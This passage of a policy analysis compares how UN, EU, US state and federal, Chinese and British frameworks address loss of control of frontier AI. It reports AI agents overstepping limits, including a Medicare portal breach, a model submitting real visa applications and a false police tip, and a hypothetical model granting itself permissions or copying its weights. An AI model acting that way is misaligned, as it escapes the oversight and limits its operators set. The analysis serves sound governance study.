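The UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI in August 2025. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Its job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and to publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and others. Digital Watch's *AI governance takes focus at UN security dialogue* (2026) places its first session in Geneva in July 2026.

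The Panel's mandate is wide enough to include loss of control, which is a risk of AI on any ordinary reading. The Panel can also study systems before their release if someone has published evidence about them. This is an advantage over the counter-terrorism texts, under which a scientist would have to connect the test case to terrorism before discussing it.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, described the Panel's first report to the June counter-terrorism conference the day before the report was due. He told the audience to expect examples of how AI was helping non-state groups with biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also mentioned a powerful model that had found thousands of weaknesses in widely used software. All of this concerns misuse, and he did not mention loss of control. The speech is weak evidence of what the report says, because he was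 speaking to counter-terrorism officials and naturally chose examples for them.

The Panel can only advise. It reviews research instead of testing models, so it depends on what developers and public institutes disclose. Participants in the Dialogue can discuss the Panel's findings but cannot order a company to change a model's permissions or report an incident. On the four questions, the two bodies may do well at naming the hazard, but they do badly at binding the developer and giving anyone the power to act.

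The General Assembly also confined both bodies to the non-military domain, as it had its March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. This exclusion is practical because armed forces keep their systems secret, and some governments might have refused to support a panel that could ask about them. It also prevents the Panel from duplicating the weapons talks. But a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model, and a model that tends to ignore instructions can do so in either setting.

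### A loss of control with military consequences

A variation on the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows how the line between civilian and military AI can cause trouble. Suppose a civilian company's agent had instead entered the defence network of a country on bad terms with the United States and started copying itself from machine to machine, and the company could not stop it. The country's officers might reasonably take an intrusion from an American company's system for an American attack.

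| UN process | What it could contribute | Why it might not cover the case |
|---|---|---|
| Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy | Help with protecting critical infrastructure | Nobody committed a terrorist act |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | Principles on testing and human control | The agent is not a weapon |
| Resolutions on military AI | A place to discuss the danger of escalation | No army was using the agent |
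| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Research on why agents exceed their instructions | The consequences are military |
| Security Council | A response to any threat to international peace | It has no specialists to examine the model, and permanent members can veto action |

The Security Council is the only one of these bodies with clear authority over the whole case. The UN Charter makes it responsible for international peace and security, whatever the cause of the threat, and it can impose binding measures. Its members have debated AI several times since 2023, but they have not given any UN body the specific job of preventing or responding to a loss of control of AI that could start a conflict.

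Grouping AI with other technologies does not create this gap. The counter-terrorism texts and the weapons talks would not cover the case because it falls outside their subjects, and the bodies that exclude military matters are the UN bodies that deal only with AI. A new resolution could let the Panel study civilian systems whose failures might have military effects, without examining any country's weapons programme. Some governments would probably resist even that, because it would be hard to study such effects without asking how their armed forces detect and respond to an attack.

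The Council could also do little with its authority until somebody explained what had happened. A frightened government would have to decide within hours whether the intrusion was deliberate, and the company's records might be the best evidence that it was not. No UN rule would require the company to share them. In the real Medicare case, the breach became public more than two months after it happened.

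## Do rules written for AI alone cover loss of control better?

Some laws written for AI alone cover loss of control far better than any framework that groups AI with other emerging technologies. Laws in California, New York and the European Union each describe the hazard and place duties on the companies that train frontier models. But other documents that deal only with AI hardly mention loss of control.

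### The EU, California, New York and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers all kinds of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

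The act refers to loss of control only in an introductory passage, which mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. But the code of practice published in July 2025 lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the developer has five days to report it. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

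The EU rules are weakest on timing, because their duties fall on developers that place a model on the European market. These developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which can happen during training, and under the code they should assess risks before release. But a company that trained a model in the United States purely for its own use could argue that these duties don't apply to it.

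The act gives officials more power than any of the other three frameworks does. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could impose them from August 2026, a year after the duties began.

California's SB 53 relies more on public reports than the EU's rules, which require disclosures to regulators, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They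 must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks a promise in its framework, but the state sets no minimum for what the company must promise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". The maximum fine is also small compared with the European limit, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover.

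SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which is useful for internal deployment, where outsiders cannot raise an alarm. In the text that AGORA reproduces, employees who manage the risk of serious incidents may report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of the Californian definitions, including the 10^26 threshold and the reference to a model "evading the control" of its developer. The Act's text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is stricter than California's law in a few places. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must also register with a new state office, disclose their main owners and pay the office's running costs.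 Repeat violations can carry a penalty of $3 million each.

New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September. The governor said then that the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

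China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which its national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, is the most direct of the four about loss of control. It warned that AI might one day gather outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is voluntary. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to organisations that develop and use a model without offering it to the public, so they leave out most internal deployment.

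| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| Names loss of control? | Yes, in the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers internal deployment? | Partly, if the model is meant for the EU market | Yes, through the company's own framework and regular summaries | Yes, in the same way | As advice only |
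| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties and fines both in effect | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |

In the test case where an unreleased model gives itself permissions, California would already have required the company to write down how it handles a model that gets around oversight. The attorney general could sue if the company had promised to suspend any model that changed its own access and then kept using this one. A company that had promised little would not have broken its commitments by doing the same. It would also probably not have to report the event.

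This protection is modest, but none of the grouped frameworks offers as much. The two state laws pass the first of the four checks, naming the hazard, and largely pass the second and third, binding the developer and applying in time. They do worst on the fourth, public capacity, where New York's law, like California's, is weak because it relies on summaries.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congress was far from a consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation. A year earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that alters its safety constraints without authorisation, which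 is very close to the test case. Under the bill, the Energy Department would evaluate advanced models, and developers that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

Other proposals would apply later or cover less. Ted Lieu's July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The model in the test case has not caused an emergency, though a company that had to build an off switch would be better prepared for one. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state AI laws for three years, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's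 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complains that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

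The last of these provisions could leave loss of control less well covered than it is now. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced it with an AI-only law that imposed a duty starting at release, California's rules on internal use would no longer apply. Trump had already ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

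In a joint letter, ARI (2026) and other safety and consumer groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They wanted evaluators to examine models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally", and states to remain free to add stricter rules.

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the politics of regulation, that Democrats will then control both chambers and that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The president could still veto it.

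### Amodei's proposals

The most detailed recent proposal for a law on frontier AI comes from a company that the law would regulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace at the frontier.

Parekh explains that developers would have to assess each frontier model when its training or internal use began, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before it is released. Government agencies or government-licensed private testers would test for loss of control as well as for dangerous skills in biology and hacking. Evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

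The government could also stop a training run, whereas Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had sought only power over deployment in June. Parekh describes the newer proposal as close to a licence to train, since an agency could act because of a model's abilities and weak safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. Amodei again wants a defined procedure for such decisions.

The speed limit is meant to slow a process in which each model helps build a better one faster than people can check the results. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new frontier model to improve future models. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which might grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

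On paper, this plan passes all four checks. An embedded evaluator might see the changed permissions in the test case within days, and would not need the company to decide whether the change counted as an incident. How well the plan worked would depend on whether the evaluators were independent and whether the agency could hire people able to judge a model, which no statute can guarantee.

Some critics think the plan is much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's position to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver should stop. Häggström assumes that six generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, so a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,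 agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further than federal law and that companies should stay liable for harm. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing to build superintelligence.

Others object to the source of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to go public. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who wants less regulation, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception"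 outside Anthropic.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can meet heavy testing requirements more easily than a new competitor can. But it is a stronger argument against letting Anthropic write the details than against the duties themselves. ARI and its allies had also demanded several of those duties.

### AI-only documents that omit the risk

Two American policy documents, both about AI alone, treat loss of control very differently. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, from October 2024, directed the US AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was also to develop tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The last two abilities are part of the loss-of-control hazard, but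 the memorandum could not require any company to take part in the tests.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 with more than 90 recommended policies, most of them concerning faster innovation, data centres and exports. The plan proposes evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with cyberattacks and weapons as its main examples. It also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, and recommends research on interpretability and control. But it does not describe a system acting outside its developer's control or require developers to prevent one. It even suggests that agencies consider a state's AI regulations when awarding certain federal money.

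These two documents become more informative next to two lists from the same administrations that group AI with other technologies.

| | Written for AI alone | AI grouped with other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | October 2024 memorandum: tests for harmful autonomous behaviour | February 2024 technology list: includes technologies for improving AI safety |
| Trump administration | July 2025 AI Action Plan: research on control, but no description of loss of control | August 2026 strategy: lists "interpretability and control", but no description of loss of control |

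The change in government seems to matter more than the change in scope. Each administration's documents have a good deal in common whether or not they cover other technologies, and the Trump administration's two texts even use similar words for the same research. If grouping AI with other technologies were the main cause, the two documents in the left-hand column would resemble each other and differ sharply from those on the right.

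Growing knowledge cannot explain the difference either, because the evidence that agents exceed their instructions became much stronger between 2024 and August 2026 while official attention to the hazard fell. But this comparison covers only four documents. The Biden memorandum is also more specific than the Biden list. Grouping could explain that, but so could the format, since a list of research fields has no room to describe hazards.

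### What can pairs of documents show?

Comparing two texts from one institution removes some of the differences between governments, but the EU's texts also differ in purpose. Its 2023 technology list was meant to protect economic security, so it treats AI mainly as something other countries might obtain. The AI Act and its code deal with how models behave, because the act was meant to protect people from unsafe products. A technology list devoted to AI would still have been about other countries obtaining it.

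The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, was about AI alone but contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added those rules during the negotiations and strengthened them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The institutions, the legal form and the focus on AI stayed the same throughout, but legislators had by then seen a general-purpose model and begun to worry about it.

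American export controls have the same purpose whether BIS writes them for many technologies or for AI alone. Both kinds miss the test case, which is good evidence that the legal instrument matters more than whether AI is grouped with other technologies. The United Nations is a weaker comparison, because its counter-terrorism text and its AI panel have almost nothing in common except that the General Assembly created both.

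Of the pairs compared, NATO's general strategy and its separate AI strategy best support the idea that grouping technologies hides risks. Both are strategies from the same alliance, and the AI strategy covers unintended behaviour. But this may only be because detailed strategies cover points that general ones leave out, rather than because grouping hid the risk.

All such comparisons suffer from selection bias. Governments that already worry about frontier AI are more likely to write laws specifically about it, and those laws will mention what worried them. California's legislators, for example, had a report from an expert group on frontier AI and listed loss of control in their opening findings. They might have written the same clauses into a law that also covered biotechnology. A legislature with no interest in the subject would not become interested just because it was asked to write a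 separate AI bill.

Comparing pairs of documents can therefore show that an institution was able to name the hazard, and roughly when it chose to, but not what the grouped text would have contained if AI had been taken out of the group. It also cannot detect displacement, because a law that a legislature never wrote leaves no text to compare.

### Counting across many documents

To avoid relying on a few chosen examples, researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used AI to rate the documents in CSET's AGORA archive by which risks each one covers. In the pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then mapped more than 950. An April 2026 update raised the number above 1,000.

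The project scores every document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the results, explains that good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description. A passing mention of "safety" would not qualify.

The documents most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare, risks from several AI agents interacting, economic and cultural devaluation, concentration of power and environmental harm. The category closest to loss of control, AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, is in neither group of five, so it must rank between sixth and nineteenth.

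Multi-agent risks rank low in the snapshot, which dates from 23 March 2026. That was before most of the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", as ARI's September letter called it, so newer documents may pay the subject more attention.

These rankings are approximate. The MIT team found that the language models tended to record coverage where a document only used governance vocabulary, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on the result for governance failure. Most of the documents are American, federal and in English, and many are proposals that never became law.

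AGORA cannot be used to compare AI-only texts with those that group AI with other technologies, because it includes documents that deal directly and substantively with AI and usually leaves out general laws that merely affect it. It does show that documents about AI often deal with privacy or security, and that a document can be entirely about AI while giving little space to systems that escape control.

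*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a smaller study published as an essay on an online forum, examines whether 21 prominent instruments impose real requirements, scoring each on many specific risks. In nearly nine out of ten combinations of an instrument and a risk, the instrument either doesn't address the risk or uses language that requires nothing. Alignment and control average 1.04, compared with 0.73 for security and conflict and 0.67 for long-term or existential risks. Control thus gets more attention than some other dangers, but the study finds almost no coverage of monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals. With only 21 instruments, a different choice of texts could easily change the averages.

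*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is an older but more international comparison. It used risk categories extracted by hand from policies in the EU, the United States and China, and from company rules. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), the 8 government frameworks and 16 corporate policies yielded 314 specific categories. The four broadest headings are system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks, and none is specifically about loss of control. The comparison predates SB 53 and the EU code, so it is best read as a record of what governments and companies worried about before the first laws on frontier models.

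### "AI" is a basket too

The objection that grouped frameworks hide risks also applies to rules for AI alone, because "artificial intelligence" is itself a group. It includes the program that chooses the next video on a social network, a bank's credit scoring, a spam filter and a frontier model that can write software for hours. These systems differ from one another at least as much as some of the technologies on the White House's list do. A video recommender can harm millions of people without evading its operator's control, and nobody needs to guard against it copying its own weights.

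A law written only for AI can therefore hide a risk in the same ways that a shared category might. Drafters who need words that fit every AI system will tend to choose privacy, fairness and transparency, which is roughly what the MIT count found. Duties designed for a hiring program start when an employer buys the program, because it can't treat an applicant unfairly before then. If legislators copy that starting point for frontier models, the duties won't cover internal deployment.

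Legislators have dealt with this in two ways. California and New York wrote laws that cover only frontier models, not AI in general. The EU passed a single act with several layers. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, and has a chapter on general-purpose models, with the most demanding duties applying only above the compute threshold. That chapter has stronger enforcement than either state law, although it is in the same act as rules on chatbots and emotion recognition.

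Rules written for AI alone don't necessarily cover loss of control either. The US outbound investment rules and Trump's June 2026 executive order both single out powerful models, but neither addresses whether developers can control them.

The EU act suggests that a broad law can cover loss of control if one part is designed around that hazard, with its own trigger and specialists. A law covering several technologies should be able to do the same if its drafters want to include such a part. The broad approach took time, however. More than four years passed between the Commission's first proposal and the first duties on general-purpose models, while California's legislature passed SB 53 within nine months of its introduction.

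## How could grouped frameworks be changed to cover frontier risks?

In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced amendments to a general cybersecurity bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers the computer systems behind essential services, from hospitals to data centres.

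Other governments could likewise add a section on AI to a general framework, or add technical thresholds that expire unless officials renew them. All their agencies could share technical advisers or incident reports. The most drastic change would be to pass a separate statute for frontier AI and keep the general rules for theft and foreign misuse.

### A part written for AI

Narayan wanted the British amendments to cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and reviews of serious AI incidents. The government tabled its clause on 19 October, a week after the speech. Ministers will set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber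 notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still progressing through Parliament.

This route is fast because the bill already had a place in the parliamentary timetable, but it leaves the rules vague. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the rules defined "frontier" and "incident".

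Those definitions would also determine what the developer in the test case had to report. It would have nothing to report if only disruptions to an essential service counted as incidents. If near misses inside AI companies also counted, it would have to report that the model had changed its own permissions, and an inspector could ask for the records. Britain could probably enforce such a duty against an American company with British offices or customers, but would have little power to enforce it against one with neither.

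A strategy can also have an AI part, as NATO's did. The AI plan that the White House promised in August could name loss of control as a risk, make one agency responsible for studying it and set a deadline. This would require few resources, but the plan would bind only the government, so the developer in the test case could ignore it.

### Thresholds with an expiry date

A list that names only "AI" leaves officials to decide which systems it covers. BIS's limits for quantum computers are more precise, and entries in its temporary 0Y521 category expire unless BIS extends them. Officials could treat frontier AI the same way, using a training compute threshold to select models and then testing them to see which are dangerous.

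Tests for loss of control would have to measure a model's behaviour as well as its skill. An examiner might put a model in a copy of a company's network, give it a long task and count how often it exceeded its permissions. Because models can often tell when they are being tested, a good score should not exempt a developer from other duties.

Keeping thresholds up to date is also difficult. In 1997 Congress required the president to give 180 days' notice before raising the export threshold for high-performance computers, and it did not shorten the wait to 60 days until 2000. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would roughly triple in 180 days. Automatic expiry prevents an old threshold from staying in force because no one reviewed it, but it can also end a control that officials still want, as happened with the geospatial software.

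Free-speech protections could also make licensing more burdensome in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include such protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic had no comparable procedure.

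A threshold could establish that the model in the test case was powerful enough to regulate. But a threshold on an export list would have no effect until somebody exported the model, so thresholds help with loss of control only if they come with a duty that applies domestically.

### One technical body for every framework

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compares AI to the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but the laws achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four people to enforce them across thousands of mills.

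A standing technical body could do similar work for every framework that covers AI. Export officials could ask it what a model can do, investment reviewers whether a foreign company's model was near the frontier, and a safety regulator whether a developer's controls worked. Each office would then need fewer specialists. BIS already relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in this way in June.

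Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the stronger of the two national bodies. It tests models for hacking skills, attacks their safeguards and studies whether people can monitor them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free testing software.

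However, AISI cannot make a company do anything. It tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords debate in which a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch.

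The institute's access also depends on the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The companies restored access after 17 days. By mid-October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The American body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is less stable. In 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which covered their software and hacking skills and how easily an attacker could hijack agents that used them. It has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few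 months.

| Late 2026 | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | More than 100 technical experts |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to enter a company or demand records | None | None, though the cyber bill may give ministers some |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

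Both bodies may get more money. Britain's October budget package included an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will apply AI to biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the American centre permanent and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew that amendment, along with a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

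More money would not make a testing body independent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that White House officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and funding. Political pressure would do more damage if a government used one body for every framework, because export officials and safety regulators would all receive the same distorted advice.

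In the test case, neither body would learn what had happened unless the developer chose to report it. The 1833 inspectors could enter any mill while it was running, but AISI and CAISSI have no comparable power. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and insufficient controls on internal deployment. With that right, AISI staff could examine the model's records and how the company had supervised it. They would still need a reason to look at that model on that day, which an incident report could provide.

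### Incident reports for several agencies

American officials have already written a definition that fits the test case almost exactly. In mid-October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for developers that train and test advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains its main term, "control incident". In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures meant to preserve human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

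The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page. A control near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They can send reports to all three agencies.

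In the test case, the changed permissions would be a control incident if they were significant, and probably a near miss if an engineer caught the change in time. A developer that followed the guidance would investigate before letting the model continue. The guidance is clearer about loss of control than the same administration's August strategy. It is also evidence that agencies responsible for many technologies, such as the NSA and CISA, can describe the hazard. The NSA (2026) took part through its Super Intelligence Security Center.

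Recent events show what such reports might contain. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October.

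A reporting deadline would have helped little in the Philadelphia case, because it would presumably have started only when Anthropic noticed the tip. Baker therefore wants companies to monitor their agents as they run. This monitoring makes good reporting more expensive than it sounds, because someone has to store and review enormous numbers of records of what the agents do.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report that included what engineers knew and when would be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. If reports also went to BIS, a developer might fear another order like the one in June. American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the information. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report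 promptly, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

An AI version could send technical details to every agency but restrict their use in penalties. Trade officials would learn whether model weights had left the country, security agencies would learn about new intrusion methods, and a safety regulator would learn which controls kept failing. Hoefer does not list BIS as a recipient, though BIS and NIST belong to the same department. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) leaves information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users for future work.

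Sharing reports abroad would be harder still. According to Telecompaper, the British bill would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would leave out Japan and South Korea.

### A separate law for frontier AI

A statute could make these measures compulsory by requiring developers to control their models from the start of training and to give a technical body access to them. BIS and the investment screeners would continue to deal with theft and foreign misuse. California, New York and the EU have parts of such a regime. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a new AI law and an oversight body (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

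In the test case, a statute of this kind could require the company to suspend the model, report the incident and let an inspector examine its controls. None of the other changes could guarantee all three steps without legislation.

One argument against regulating frontier AI separately is that it could create duplicate regulators. A hospital using a frontier model might have to satisfy a health regulator and an AI regulator with different ideas of safety. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", by existing expert regulators (Clark (2025), *AI Security Institute*). This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software, but no existing regulator is responsible for a model that only its developer has used.

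Separating the regimes can also create gaps between them, especially when the legal definition of AI becomes outdated. A law that selected models by training compute might miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous because its developer had found a more efficient training method. Officials who ran the general rules might assume the AI regulator was overseeing that model.

Recent American experience suggests that security agencies would not lose interest in AI once it had its own office. The NSA still runs its own AI centre alongside the Commerce Department's CAISI, and the White House is drawing CAISI's staff closer. The greater danger at present may be that security officials take over the specialist body and pay more attention to foreign enemies than to accidents.

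The House of Commons business committee did not think any single approach would be enough, so it suggested combining targeted regulation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wanted the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together, which tends not to happen when AI is regulated separately.

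### Nuclear energy had its own law

The United States gave nuclear energy a separate regime in 1946 and opened the field to private power companies in 1954. General export controls still apply alongside the nuclear-specific ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of reactors and fuel, the Energy Department controls the sharing of nuclear know-how, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use equipment. Exporters therefore have to work out which of the three agencies to ask, but the government remained concerned about foreign misuse under the separate regime.

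Federal nuclear law also had a gap for half a century. It covered radioactive material from reactors but not radium or isotopes made in particle accelerators, although these could be just as harmful. The states had to regulate them until Congress changed the law's definition to include them in 2005.

A specialist agency may not be independent either. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CAISSI, whose new name includes "Advancing Innovation", could face a similar conflict if it became a regulator.

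Nuclear regulation is most useful as a model for supervision inside a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating power plant, and operators must report many kinds of event within one to eight hours, including some that harm nobody. The lessons from those reports must also reach other operators. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the state of the reactor but recovered. The regulator knew about the event, but its lessons did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open there too, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

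An AI regulator would have a harder job than a nuclear regulator in some ways. Inspectors can count fuel rods, and a reactor stays in one place, but a developer can copy a model or change its permissions in seconds.

### Nanotechnology stayed within general law

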